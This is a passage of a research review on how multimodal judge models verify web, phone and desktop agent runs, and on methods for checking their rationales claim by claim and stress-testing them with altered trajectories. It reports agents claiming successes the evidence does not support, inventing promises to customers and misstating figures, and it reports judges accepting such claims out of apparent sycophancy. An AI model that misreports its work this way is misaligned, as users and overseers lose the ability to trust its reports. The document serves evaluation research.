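Evidence in a judge's input can have less influence when something more vivid is added. In the last column, adding a screenshot of the final page cut the share of repeated actions the judge caught from 59% to 19%, even though they show up in the action list, which it always had. When it did flag repetition, it was right more often with the screenshot (92% against 78%), so the screenshot seems to have raised the judge's threshold for reporting this fault.

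Lù and colleagues used GPT-4o to rebuild two versions of Pan and colleagues' judge, one that saw screenshots and one that read captions instead. Precision across all benchmarks was nearly the same, at 67.7% with captions and 67.6% with screenshots. On VisualWebArena, where tasks often depend on a picture, precision was lower with captions (56.0%) than with screenshots (61.2%). On WorkArena++, which consists of office workflows, it was higher with captions.

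A judge that sees only the end of a run may reject too many successful runs rather than approve too many failed ones. In the study by Wang, Gu and colleagues, a GPT-5-mini judge given only the last screen and its text outline had a TPR of 61.9% and a TNR of 92.7%, the latter calculated from the published balanced accuracy. The same model given up to 48 screenshots from the whole run had a TPR of 95.1% and a TNR of 85.9%. The prompts also differed, so the screenshots may not account for the entire change.

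*Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) raises two further problems with the input: a long run may dilute the important evidence, and recorded screens omit part of the computer's state. Andrade and colleagues' results by run length do not support the first. Averaged over three models, TNR on OSWorld rose from 41% for runs of up to ten steps to 89% for runs of more than 30. However, only 2% of those long runs succeeded, and many of the agents had gone obviously astray, so the results do not show how well a verifier judges a long run in which a competent agent makes one mistake.

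The evidence for the second problem is stronger. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two automatic evaluators with human verdicts on 120 desktop tasks. A script that read the application's state agreed with the humans on 113. A model that picked out relevant steps and examined their screenshots agreed on 95, even though it could ask for more screenshots. When the work is in a terminal, such a judge sees a narrow window of text and has to infer the rest. It may then report the inference as something it saw.

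### Misreading the screen

Andrade and colleagues attribute many of their improved verifier's remaining errors to weak perception, as in the runs where it miscounted objects. They base this on reading individual cases, not on a measured rate. In their VisualWebArena test, numbered boxes around clickable elements raised the true negative rate only from 44% to 47%, so trouble telling those elements apart probably doesn't cause most false approvals there.

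Image quality has a clearer effect. Wang, Gu and colleagues gave the judge different numbers of screenshots within a fixed total budget, so more screenshots meant smaller ones. With GPT-5-mini, accuracy was 91.2% for 16 screenshots at a quarter of full resolution, 90.6% for 48 at a sixteenth, and 86.6% for 192 at a sixty-fourth. Only 12 of the 931 runs had more than 48 screens, so going from 48 to 192 added almost no evidence and mainly shrank the pictures. The four-point drop is therefore a fairly clean estimate of how much illegible screens reduce accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL lost about three points in the same step.

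### Errors that nearly every mobile judge makes

A judge's mistake may come from an unlucky prompt. To find more basic mistakes, Wang, Gu and colleagues tested five judging methods from existing benchmarks, each with GPT-5-mini and with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and collected the runs that at least four of the five methods misjudged. They examined the screenshots and the judges' reasons and sorted the cases into seven categories.

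| Category | What goes wrong | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Successes rejected* | | *30* | *7* |
| Last-frame anchoring | The judge relies on the last screen and misses earlier evidence | 12 | 1 |
| Unfamiliar success state | The judge demands more than the task requires | 9 | 4 |
| Invisible state change | The change does not show on any screen | 7 | 1 |
| Verification gap | No screen confirms a step such as a deletion or a changed setting | 2 | 1 |
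| *Failures approved* | | *18* | *71* |
| Constraint violation | The judge overlooks a condition such as "nearest" | 5 | 27 |
| Partial completion | The agent did only part of the task | 5 | 27 |
| Surface UI match | The screen merely looks like the right result | 8 | 17 |
| **Total** | | **48** | **78** |

GPT-5-mini mostly errs by rejecting successful runs, while Qwen2.5-VL mostly errs by approving failed ones. But Qwen2.5-VL also approved 17 of the 18 failed runs that GPT-5-mini approved.

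The false approvals closely resemble the shopping runs. In one, the user asks for the nearest parking lot, the agent opens some parking lot from a map search, and the judges accept it without comparing distances. In another, the agent types the right text into a note but never saves it. In a third, the screen shows flights from Hong Kong to London on the requested date, but the agent never identifies the cheapest one, which the user asked for. The judges apparently could read these screens but skipped a requirement.

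None of the seven categories covers misread images, so a miscount would have gone under another one. The analysis therefore can't rule out perception as a cause, but it does suggest that judges often make mistakes on legible screens.

Input partly explains last-frame anchoring, because two of the five methods relied mainly on the last screenshot. But a case made the list only if at least four methods judged it wrongly, so in each of GPT-5-mini's 12 cases, at least two methods with access to the earlier steps also reached the wrong verdict.

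The errors in the nine GPT-5-mini cases of invisible changes and verification gaps are somewhat understandable. In one, the agent added songs to a playing queue but never opened the queue, so no screen showed its contents. A judge that writes "the run does not confirm this" gives a grounded reason but still reaches the wrong verdict. Requiring visible evidence for every claim will lead judges to reject some successful runs.

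Two raters independently sorted 30 of the cases and agreed on 29, so the categories seem easy to apply. The counts cover only errors that most methods share, and the study did not check individual claims. In the parking lot case, "the agent found the nearest one" would be ungrounded, while "the agent opened a parking lot" would be true but incomplete.

### Judges built on 2026 models

Newer models still make errors, though the evidence so far is limited. *MobileGym* (2026), a simulation platform for phone agents, includes a manual audit of Qwen3.6-Plus as a judge of runs on real devices. The judge got all 30 obvious failures right and misjudged 12 of the other 118 runs, or 10.2%. GPT-5.4 had the same overall error rate on the same recordings, but its errors were distributed differently between the agents. Because the overall rates match, the errors are unlikely to come from a quirk of one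 model.

The judge's error rate on an agent rose slightly after the agent was trained, from 8.5% to 11.9%. *MobileGym* suggests that the trained agent's more complex runs contain more statements that can mislead a judge. The increase would fit the pattern of stronger agents being harder to judge, but it was only from five errors to seven, which could easily be chance.

### Possible roots in training

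Andrade and colleagues offer two hypotheses about the origin of agreement bias. The first is pretraining. Earlier research by Allen-Zhu and Li indicates that a model may store a fact but fail to retrieve it when the prompt is framed unhelpfully. A verifier might likewise have stored the fact that a purchase requires a checkout but fail to apply it when reviewing a plausible run. The second is training on human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly. Sharma and colleagues' work on sycophancy found that models can learn to produce answers that please raters at the expense of the truth. Lù and colleagues cite the same work when they discuss how their judges accept an agent's mistaken reasoning.

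Neither group tested these explanations. A direct test would compare how the same model performs as a verifier before and after feedback training, or change the pretraining data, which is expensive. The knowledge-retrieval idea has some indirect support, since models describe the right steps when asked in advance and then don't notice when those steps are missing from the run.

The mobile results do not fit well with the idea that training simply makes models agreeable. Wang, Gu and colleagues combined six judging methods with five models. In their published figures, 19 of the 30 combinations wrongly approved failures at a higher rate than they wrongly rejected successes, nine did the reverse, and two had equal rates. All six Qwen2.5-VL judges erred towards approval, while GPT-5-mini erred in either direction depending on the method. Training may well set a tendency, but the prompt and the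 input can reverse it, so anyone relying on a verifier has to measure both error rates in the exact configuration they use.

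## Checking a verifier's reasons claim by claim

Error rates measure a verifier's verdicts, so they don't show whether its reasons are true. To check the reasons, a person or a second model must compare each claim in the rationale with the run, because invented statements often appear alongside accurate ones, as in the canvas print rationale.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the rationale into single claims that a checker can test separately.
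2. For each claim, write down which screen or action would show it to be true.
3. Search every screenshot and recorded action for that evidence.
4. Label the claim according to what the search found.
5. Set aside the claims that the run does not support, and ask whether the rest still justify the verdict.

*The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) is a close precedent. It split written critiques of models' answers into the smallest self-contained statements and had GPT-4 judge whether each was factual. GPT-4 matched the human labels on 88% to 89% of statements, about as often as a separate human reader did (86% to 90%). But the critiques were about text, so GPT-4 did not have to find evidence in a series of screenshots.

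### Splitting the rationale

A checker that doesn't split a compound sentence into separate claims may accept the whole sentence because part of it is true. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a paper on automatic fact-checking, describes this pattern. For example, a checker might accept "The agent sorted by price and bought the first kettle" because the run ends on an order confirmation, even if the agent never used the sort menu.

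Splitting can also go too far. If "the agent bought the cheapest kettle that holds at least 1.5 litres" is split carelessly, one of the resulting claims is "the kettle was the cheapest". This drops the size condition and may well be false, since the shop probably sells smaller kettles for less. The claim about price has to keep the size condition. *The Warrant Gap* (2026), also on fact-checking, warns that aggressive splitting can strip out context. It calls evidence an "undercutter" if it seems to support a claim until it is read in context. For example, a price of £19 on a product page is an undercutter if the next line reads "with trade-in".

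*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) proposes that splitting a claim into parts helps only when the checker can match evidence to each part and label the parts reliably, and that it can otherwise make fact-checking worse.

Current models seem able to handle the splitting. *VetScore* (2026), which covers long answers to veterinary questions, includes a manual review of 120 splits. The reviewers found problems in 11. Five slightly changed the meaning, three were incomplete, two left a reference such as "it" unresolved, and one produced an uninformative claim. None invented or dropped a claim, and correcting the faulty splits made little difference to the scores.

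*FaithScore* (2023), a method for checking what models write about an image, checks only the parts that describe the image. Similarly, someone checking a rationale can skip opinions such as "this was a sensible approach", but needs to replace "completed all necessary steps" with a list of the steps and check those.

### Deciding what would count as evidence

The checker should write down the required evidence before opening the run. Otherwise, the checker can easily find something relevant and decide afterwards that it was enough. Results from Sun and colleagues give some support to separating the task of deciding what evidence is needed from the task of judging what is there. GPT-4 was roughly 3 to 6 points less accurate when it had to work out the correct answer and judge the statements in one step than when it was given an answer.

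*EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) provides useful rules for writing such requirements. The benchmark tests whether a web agent's answer rests on what the agent saw during its run. For each task, annotators listed a few facts that the agent must have seen. Each fact has to be visible in the screenshots, necessary to justify the answer, and independent of any particular answer or route through the site. To test whether a fact was necessary, annotators asked whether the answer would be a lucky guess if that fact had not been verified. Two annotators independently wrote lists for the same 50 tasks, and a third judged the lists equivalent on 48.

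These rules also suit a verifier's rationale. For example, a claim that a purchase was made needs an order confirmation, which could be a page, a pop-up or an entry in the order history.

The search then has to cover the whole run, and the agent's own account doesn't count as proof. Under the judge prompt in *OS-Themis* (2026), a system for scoring agents that operate graphical interfaces, even the recorded action shows only what the agent intended, and proof has to come from the screens before and after it. The EVIDENT judge doesn't accept actions as evidence either. Both rules are too strict for a verifier's rationale, because many of its claims are about the actions themselves.

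### Labelling the claims

Rosset and colleagues use five labels when their verifier compares an agent's claims with its screenshots:

| Label | Meaning | Example | Counts against the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | The screenshots show the opposite | A booking calendar is on the screen, but the agent reports that there is no booking system | Yes |
| Fabrication | The claim has no basis at all | The agent states a price that appears in no screenshot | Yes |
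| Omission | The agent did not view everything it needed | Asked for the top ice hockey team in the NHL's Western Conference, the agent checks the Central Division but never the Pacific Division | Yes |
| Supported inference from absence | No page shows the thing, and people would not generally expect it to exist | The agent finds no booking controls anywhere and reports that online booking is unavailable | No |
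| Visual confirmation | The agent leaves a fact unstated, but the screenshots confirm it | The agent lists female cardiologists without giving their gender, and their photos support the choice | No |

A contradiction can be as small as one wrong number. In one run, the agent had to report on an image-captioning model. The abstract of the model's paper, which the agent had opened, gives an improvement of 2.8% on CIDEr, a measure of caption quality, but the agent reported 6.2%. A checker that looked only for a CIDEr improvement would have passed this claim, so it has to compare the numbers too.

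Rosset and colleagues also keep a list of agent errors that separates false statements about a page from false statements about an action. This distinction determines where to look when checking a rationale. Checking "the kettle costs £24" requires a screenshot, while checking "the agent sorted the list" requires a recorded action or a screen that shows its effect.

Rosset and colleagues designed these labels for agents' claims, and Nam and colleagues designed EVIDENT for agents' answers. Applying either scheme to a verifier's rationale is an adaptation that neither paper tests. Contradiction and fabrication apply with little change. Omission is harder to adapt, because the agent could have opened the Pacific Division page, whereas an ordinary verifier has only the run it receives. The verifier makes an error if it writes that the agent found the conference's top team when no screen shows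 the Pacific standings. It could instead have written that the run does not contain enough evidence to decide.

### When the evidence is absent

A checker who finds a contradiction can point to the screen that shows it, but when evidence is absent, the checker has to decide what its absence means. In the booking example, the checker must judge whether the agent viewed all the relevant pages and whether to expect online booking to exist. The second judgment is easy for the NHL, which certainly has a Pacific Division. It is much harder for a small restaurant's booking system, and two careful checkers could label the same claim differently.

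The evidence needed to check a negative claim depends on whether the claim is about the agent or the website. A complete trajectory lists all the agent's actions, so the lack of any checkout step is strong evidence that the agent never checked out. But the trajectory shows only the parts of the shop that the agent saw, which might include just eight kettles out of forty. Supporting the claim that the shop has no cheaper kettle therefore requires something like a full list sorted by price.

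Background knowledge makes these cases harder because it makes unsupported claims sound right. One annotator for Rosset and colleagues described initially giving an agent credit in a run about UPS parcel locations because the services it listed "sounded like normal UPS services". After reading the verifier's reasons, the annotator went back to the screenshots and realised that none of those services appeared there.

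Models have a related problem with conflicting evidence. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested language-model judges on claims with such evidence and found that they often picked a side even though they could answer "conflicting". Having them list the evidence on both sides before answering corrected about half of these errors at best (24 of 44 for one judge and 30 of 72 for another). In one set of results, this step removed 17 unjustified choices of a side but added 11 unjustified "conflicting" labels. So a model used as a checker needs a "cannot tell" label, and someone has to test whether it uses the label correctly.

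The *OS-Themis* prompt has such a label, "uncertain", and requires the judge to explain what proof is missing. In *VeriCUA*, an uncertain judge can send a second agent, called the probe, to inspect the application and gather more evidence. The probe might settle whether an order exists, but only while the environment is still running. Finding the order would show that the verifier's claim was true, but the original rationale would still be ungrounded.

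### How often agents' answers lack support

EVIDENT has 220 tasks on real websites, 70 in English and 150 in Korean. Some require the agent to match everyday words to a site's own labels. Others depend on unstated needs, such as furniture for a tiny flat with occasional guests, or on visual cues, such as a badge on a trainer listing.

The main judge, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B, works in three steps:

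1. **Evidence extraction.** The judge transcribes the text in each screenshot and describes relevant icons, photos and layout. It makes no judgment about success.
2. **Mapping.** It splits the agent's answer into claims, then matches the claims and the task's required facts to items in the extracted text.
3. **Rubric judgment.** It reviews the matches and decides whether the answer completes the task, whether the run contains the required evidence, and whether that evidence supports every core claim. It also scores some diagnostic criteria that do not affect the main results.

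The prompt for the last step includes a test that a human checker could also use. A claim fails if explaining why the evidence supports it requires a word like "likely", "suggests" or "implies".

A run that completes the task is a true success if the agent saw the required evidence and the evidence supports its core claims. It is a hallucinated success if the agent never saw some of the required evidence. It is a claim-ungrounded success if the agent saw the required evidence but made core claims that go beyond it.

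One hallucinated success comes from Coursera, a website for online courses. The user works in finance, has no technical background, and wants a beginner-friendly certificate in data analytics. The agent waits on the home page for two steps and then recommends a Google certificate, with details of its curriculum and the jobs it could lead to. The home page shows that the certificate exists, but nothing in the run shows that it suits beginners. The judge for this example, GPT-5.4 mini, wrongly accepted the course title as evidence of the curriculum, and Nam and colleagues corrected the label themselves.

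The table gives the share of tasks that three commercial agents completed, and the share that were true successes.

| Model behind the agent | English, completed | English, true success | Korean, completed | Korean, true success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.1% | 55.7% | 81.3% | 45.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.0% | 35.7% | 74.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 51.4% | 56.7% | 27.3% |

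Across both languages, the Gemini agent completed 83.2% of the tasks. True successes made up 48.6% of all its runs, claim-ungrounded successes 21.8% and hallucinated successes 12.7%. About four in ten of its apparent successes therefore lacked adequate support. The English and Korean tasks use different websites, so the gap between their results may have little to do with language.

These rates describe agents' answers, and verifiers' rationales could be better or worse. But the rates do show how much unsupported material a verifier may encounter when reviewing a run that looks successful.

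### Six claims from one rationale

The run and the rationale in this example are fictional. The task is "Buy the cheapest electric kettle in this shop that holds at least 1.5 litres." The agent searches for "electric kettle" and reaches a page that shows 8 of 40 results, with the sort menu set to "Relevance". It opens a £24 kettle, adds it to the cart, places the order and reaches a confirmation page. The verifier approves the run and writes:

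> The agent searched for electric kettles and sorted the results by price. It chose the cheapest kettle that holds at least 1.5 litres. The product page gives a capacity of 1.7 litres. The agent placed the order, and delivery was free.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What the run contains | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent searched for electric kettles | A typed search or its results page | Both | Supported |
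| The agent sorted the results by price | A click on the sort menu, or a menu set to price | No such click, and the menu reads "Relevance" | Contradiction |
| The kettle was the cheapest that holds at least 1.5 litres | The price and capacity of every possible rival | Only 8 of the 40 results | Omission |
| The product page gives a capacity of 1.7 litres | That figure on the product page | The figure | Supported |
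| The agent placed the order | A screen that confirms it | The confirmation page | Supported |
| Delivery was free | A delivery charge of zero | No mention of delivery charges | Fabrication |

The share of unsupported claims is

$$u = \frac{\text{unsupported claims}}{\text{all claims}} = \frac{3}{6} = 50\%$$

The checker compares the three supported claims with the task to see whether they still justify the verdict of success. They show that the agent bought an electric kettle of the right size but not that it was the cheapest, so they don't justify the verdict. The claim about delivery makes no difference, because the user never asked for free delivery.

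The verdict could still be right, since this may well be the cheapest suitable kettle. Changing the verdict to "failure" would be unsupported too. It is better to mark the run as unresolved, or to check the shop's prices at the time of the run if they are still available.

The share of unsupported claims is useful for comparing many rationales but poor for judging a single one. It depends on how finely the checker splits the text. Dividing the search claim into "typed the words" and "opened the results" would lower the share to 3/7, or 43%. And if only one claim in ten is unsupported, it may still be the only one that matters. The judge prompt in *WebGym* (2026), a training environment for web agents, avoids the problem by failing an agent's answer if the screenshots leave any claim unverified. That rule would be too harsh for a verifier's rationale, because a sound verdict could be rejected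 over the remark about free delivery.

Comparing the remaining claims with the task also catches rationales that are true but incomplete, like the approval of the red blanket run. Sun and colleagues measure completeness separately, as the share of points in a reference critique that also appear in the critique under review.

This last step does not show whether the rationale is faithful. In *MM-SCALE*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked six vision-language models to rate how morally acceptable an action was in a pictured situation and to explain the rating. In cases where people had relied at least partly on the picture, 54% to 79% of the rationales, depending on the model, rested on the written description alone or on nothing, although the models often described the picture. When the researchers replaced pictures with a grey patch, the rating often stayed the same, even when the rationale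 had seemed to depend on the picture. Crossing out a claim on paper therefore can't predict what a verifier would do without the evidence, and finding out requires running the verifier again on changed input.

### The checker's own mistakes

A model that reads screenshots to check rationales is itself a multimodal verifier, so it can have the same faults. Nam and colleagues compared three judge models' labels with human labels on 126 runs, where each label was either task failure or one of the three kinds of success. The judges agreed with people on 88.1%, 91.3% and 92.1% of the runs. Agreement was lowest on the visual tasks, at 83% to 86%. Most disagreements were about the evidence, and few were about whether the agent had completed the task.

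In a separate review, three annotators looked at all 27 runs by the Gemini agent that the main judge had labelled as hallucinated successes. All three confirmed the label for 25. This is good evidence that the label is usually correct when the judge applies it. The review doesn't show how many hallucinated successes the judge missed, because it covered only runs the judge had flagged. Both studies also compare labels for whole runs, so they don't give an error rate for individual claims.

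When the screenshots were first turned into text, the main judge agreed with people on 89% to 97% of runs, depending on their length. With three kinds of direct image input, agreement was only 58% to 72%. But later steps can't use details that the extraction leaves out. On Chairish, a furniture website, an agent recommended a piece and mentioned its round tabletop and slim legs. The product photo showed both, and the human annotator recorded a true success. The extracted text did not describe those details, and all three judges got the run wrong.

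Missing photos caused a different mix of errors when an agent had to choose a family-friendly recreation area by looking at photos. The agent had looked at them but wrongly said that they showed a child playing in the sand. The human label was claim-ungrounded success, which none of the three judges chose. The main judge accepted the claim about the child. The GPT and Gemini judges had only text in their extracted evidence, so they concluded that the agent had not seen the required evidence.

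A judge can also require more evidence than its instructions call for. One user asked whether any storm warning was active around Oklahoma City. The agent used the weather site's search box and answered that there was none. The human annotator and the GPT judge accepted this, but Qwen and Gemini failed the run because the agent hadn't opened the city's alerts page. This is another claim about absence, and the alerts page would arguably have been stronger evidence than search results. But the judge's instructions are to decide whether the answer completes the task, without requiring grounding, so the two judges shouldn't have rejected a correct answer over its evidence.

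Judging what a verdict depends on may be harder than checking single facts. Park and colleagues used a checker that labeled whether each rationale relied on the text, the picture or both. When they had people review 200 of these labels, the reviewers agreed with 71.5%. Most disagreements were over whether a rationale needed the picture alone or both the picture and the text.

### When a person has to look

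A person should open the original screenshots whenever the verdict depends on a photo, a badge, a colour or a position on the page. Extracted text is not enough to check these visual details, and a detail's absence from the text is no reason to call it a fabrication. Agreement between several model checkers is weak evidence if they all work from extracted text, as the Chairish case shows.

A person also needs to check a claim that something is absent if the verdict depends on it and its label depends on what one would expect a website to contain. Claims that the checker marks "cannot tell", or on which two checkers disagree, need human review only if the verdict depends on them. A disputed remark about free delivery that doesn't affect the verdict can be left unreviewed.

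Human review of a random sample of the rationales that the checker passed is also worthwhile, because reviewing only the flagged ones will never uncover a false claim that it accepted. Reviewers, like a model checker, should write down the evidence they need before they look. The annotator in the UPS case had the screenshots and still filled the gap from memory.

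## Testing a verifier with altered trajectories

Comparing a rationale with the run shows whether its claims are true, but not whether the verifier used the evidence it cites. One way to test this is to alter the run and have the verifier judge it again. If the verifier relied on an order confirmation page, for example, removing that page should change its reasons. The verdict should also change, unless something else in the run shows that the order went through.

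### Three ways to alter a run

In the earlier example, the task is "Buy the cheapest electric kettle in this shop". The agent sorts the list by price, orders the first kettle, reaches a confirmation page and tells the user that the kettle is on its way. The verifier approves the run. A tester can then alter the run by inserting a fault, removing or replacing the decisive screenshot, or removing the agent's commentary.

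| Alteration | Example | Verdict from a grounded verifier | Reasons from a grounded verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a fault | The run ends before the click on "Place order" | Failure | The agent never placed the order |
| Remove the decisive screenshot | The confirmation page is missing, but the click remains | "Cannot tell", or no approval | No screen confirms the order |
| Replace the decisive screenshot | A "card declined" page follows the click | Failure | The shop declined the card |
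| Remove the commentary | The agent's reasoning and closing message are missing | Success, as before | The same screens as before |

Even if the tester removes the confirmation page from the trajectory, the agent has still bought the kettle, so an oracle would still pass the run. The verifier's rationale therefore matters more in this test than whether its verdict agrees with the oracle's. If the rationale still describes a confirmation page, that description has no basis in the altered trajectory.

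The tester also needs a control, such as removing a screenshot of the shop's home page. If that changes the verdict as often as removing the confirmation page does, the verifier is probably reacting to a screenshot being missing rather than to the lost evidence.

Removing the agent's commentary is most informative on a failed run where the agent claims success. A grounded verifier rejects the run with or without the claim. But if the task asks for an answer, the tester has to leave the answer in, because the task is incomplete without it.

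### Paired discrimination

A verifier that rejects half of the runs with inserted faults may have detected half of the faults, or it may reject half of all runs regardless of what they contain. Comparing these verdicts with its verdicts on the clean originals shows which explanation is right.

Paired discrimination is how often a verifier flags faulty runs, minus how often it flags the clean runs they were made from. To flag a run is to report a fault in it. For $n$ pairs,

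$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - c_i) = \frac{b_{10} - b_{01}}{n}$$

where $f_i$ is 1 if the verifier flags the faulty run in pair $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is the same for the clean original. The count $b_{10}$ is the number of pairs in which the verifier flags only the faulty run, and $b_{01}$ is the number in which it flags only the clean one.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, supplies real numbers. A language model judged 50 customer-service runs in which the agent's reply contained an invented promise, and also judged the 50 clean originals:

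| | Clean original flagged | Clean original passed |
|---|---|---|
| **Faulty run flagged** | 15 | 10 |
| **Faulty run passed** | 2 | 23 |

The judge flagged 25 of the 50 faulty runs and 17 of the clean ones. In 10 pairs it flagged only the faulty run, and in 2 it flagged only the clean one, so its paired discrimination is (10 − 2)/50, or +0.16. If the invented promise had no effect on the verdict, these 12 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would happen about 4% of the time. The judge therefore probably detects some invented promises, but far fewer than half.

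If flagging a run means rejecting it, the measure follows directly from the two error rates on the same pairs:

$$\Delta = TNR - (1 - TPR) = TPR + TNR - 1$$

A verifier that rejects everything scores zero, as does one that approves everything. A perfect verifier scores +1.

### A support desk with known faults

Mohammadi built a simulated support desk where an agent handles refund requests. The agent has to verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, check eligibility, refund the exact amount or pass the case on, and reply. A fixed script does all this correctly. To make a faulty run, a program changes one step of the script's run and replays the result, so that the system's later responses fit the change. This gives an exact label, without human annotators, for each of the 400 runs, of which 100 are clean and 50 have each of six faults.

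Two judges used the same model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters. One was given only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, while the other was given every step and told to check each one. Each cell gives the share of faulty runs flagged, followed by the paired discrimination.

| Fault | Reply changed? | Judge that saw only the reply | Judge told to check each step |
|---|---|---|---|
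| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | No | 34%, 0.00 | 100%, +1.00 |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | No | 34%, 0.00 | 100%, +1.00 |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 74%, 0.00 | 100%, +1.00 |
| Refunds the wrong amount | No | 76%, 0.00 | 100%, +1.00 |
| Stops before finishing | Yes | 100%, +0.66 | 96%, +0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50%, +0.16 | 18%, +0.18 |
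| *Clean runs flagged* | | *33%* | *0%* |

The discrimination figures cover the 251 faulty runs whose clean originals were among the 100 that the judges reviewed.

The reply-only judge could not have detected the first four faults, because it received the same text for the faulty run and the clean one. It still flagged 34% to 76% of them. Its flags depended on the kind of request. It flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds, but none of 50 clean cases that the agent passed on because the order was too old, non-refundable or someone else's. The two faults that can occur only in refunds therefore had the highest detection rates. When Mohammadi reran the test on newer model-serving software, these rates fell to between 20% and 26%, and discrimination stayed at zero.

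The judge told to check each step differed in both its input and its instructions, so Mohammadi tested the two separately. When the model saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, its discrimination on the four faults that leave the reply unchanged was +0.69. It caught every refund for the wrong amount or without an eligibility check, but only 6 of the 50 runs that looked up the order twice. The model could not detect any of these faults without seeing the steps, and telling it to check each step raised the score to +1.00.

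Neither judge was good at checking the reply itself. In one faulty run, the agent told the customer that it had cancelled a subscription, although no subscription appears in the run. The step-checking judge went through all six steps, wrote that the agent had followed the procedure correctly, and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. It missed 41 of the 50 invented promises, and in at least 11 of those cases its rationale mentioned the invented content and accepted it. It caught all eight runs with the sentence promising a voucher, but only one of the 42 runs with one of the other three promises.

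A smaller judge, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, flagged 397 of the 400 runs. It flagged 99% of the faulty runs, but its paired discrimination was about zero. It wrote only 15 different rationales for the 400 runs.

This testbed is text-only. Its judges read an exact log of each call and response, but a multimodal verifier has to get much of this information from screenshots, which it may misread. The perfect scores on four faults therefore don't show that a verifier would do as well with screenshots.

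### What zero false alarms in 100 runs allows

The step-checking judge flagged none of the 100 clean runs. That does not make its false-alarm rate zero, because a judge with a low rate can easily get through 100 runs without an error. If the true rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of no false alarms is $(1-p)^{100}$. The upper end of a 95% confidence interval is the rate at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

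$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.025^{1/100} \approx 3.6\%$$

The difference between a false-alarm rate of 0% and one of 3.6% matters when faults are rare. Mohammadi calculates that if 5% of real runs were faulty, every flag would be correct at 0%, but only 55% would be at 3.6%. Lowering the upper limit to 1% would take about 370 clean runs without a false alarm.

Even then, the limit would apply only to runs like those in the test, and the clean runs here all came from one script. Mohammadi also had the Qwen model act as the agent in 60 runs and used a rule-based checker to label them. When told to check each step, the judge flagged 4 (8.5%) of the 47 runs that the checker passed. All four contained a repeated call. The checker cannot detect two of the six fault types, so some of these flags may have been right.

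### More faults to insert

KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, defines nine ways to alter an agent's run, also in text. Five of them tamper with the agent's use of tools:

- change the value of an argument
- remove a required argument
- add a meaningless argument
- swap one tool for another
- insert a call to a tool that does not exist

The other alterations remove an intermediate step, corrupt a tool's result, cut the run off halfway, or pad it with repeated steps. Padding is useful because it makes the faulty run longer than the original, which exposes a judge that treats length as a sign of thorough work.

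The judge in BabelJudge sees the original and the altered run together and chooses the better one. It does this twice, with the order reversed the second time, so that any preference for whichever run comes first will show up. This is probably easier than approving or rejecting a single run, since the judge can look for differences.

BabelJudge reports no results for the altered trajectories, only for written answers in four languages, judged by a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. That model made the same choice in both orders on 67% of items in Hindi and only 48% in Swahili. These figures don't show how well the model would judge agents, but they are a good reason to test both orders when a judge compares two runs.

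KC's method assumes that every alteration makes the run worse. That assumption is safe for a run cut off halfway, but removing an unnecessary step might improve the run. Some edits also change the record without rerunning the agent's actions, so a corrupted result may not match what the agent does next. Mohammadi's replay method largely avoids this mismatch. A tester could do the same with a practice shop that resets between runs, by having a script skip the sort menu and buy the first kettle, then saving the real screenshots.

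### Changing what the verifier sees

*Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest existing test with images. Vision-language models see pictures of successful runs in a simple grid world, where tasks include opening doors in order and avoiding hazards. Each successful run is paired with a failed version, made by changing something in the world and replaying the same actions. The judge gets a pair right if it accepts the success and rejects the failure.

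On 432 pairs, GPT-5.4 got 32.2% right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 8.8%. Tossing a coin for each run would get 25% right, because this measure counts $b_{10}$ without subtracting $b_{01}$. Claude scored below that, probably because it rejects most runs. In a smaller version of the test, it accepted only 25% of the successes.

Zhang and colleagues also showed the same runs in two image layouts to see whether the verdicts stayed the same. GPT-5.4 was perfectly consistent across the 18 pairs, but only because it rejected nearly everything, including 94% of the successful runs. A verifier that ignores its input will pass any test that measures only whether verdicts stay the same, so a test also needs changes that should alter the verdict.

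A verifier may also miss a change because it cannot interpret the images. On a set of 98 pairs, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 46.9% to 76.5% when it received a description of the world's state instead of images. A verifier that does not react to a replacement screenshot may therefore have misread it rather than overlooked it. Asking the verifier to describe the screenshot in isolation would help distinguish the two.

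Zhang and colleagues include runs with some of the early visual evidence removed, but they score only the verdicts, not the reasons. Two studies of computer-use agents also varied the screenshots given to the judge and compared only its judgments. In *RiOSWorld* (2025), a benchmark of risky behaviour by such agents, removing the screenshots made little difference overall, though it mattered more on tasks involving office software and user accounts.

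*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 1,019 human-labelled runs from websites, phones and desktop computers. The judges normally received the last five screenshots, along with the agent's actions and reasoning. Showing them only the last three screenshots, or the first and the last two, changed 5% to 7% of individual verdicts. Rerunning a judge on identical input with some randomness changed 6% to 9%, so the choice of screenshots had no clear effect. The paper concludes that the text drives the verdict and the visual cues barely matter. The experiment supports a weaker claim, because every variation kept the final two screens, which often contain the deciding evidence.

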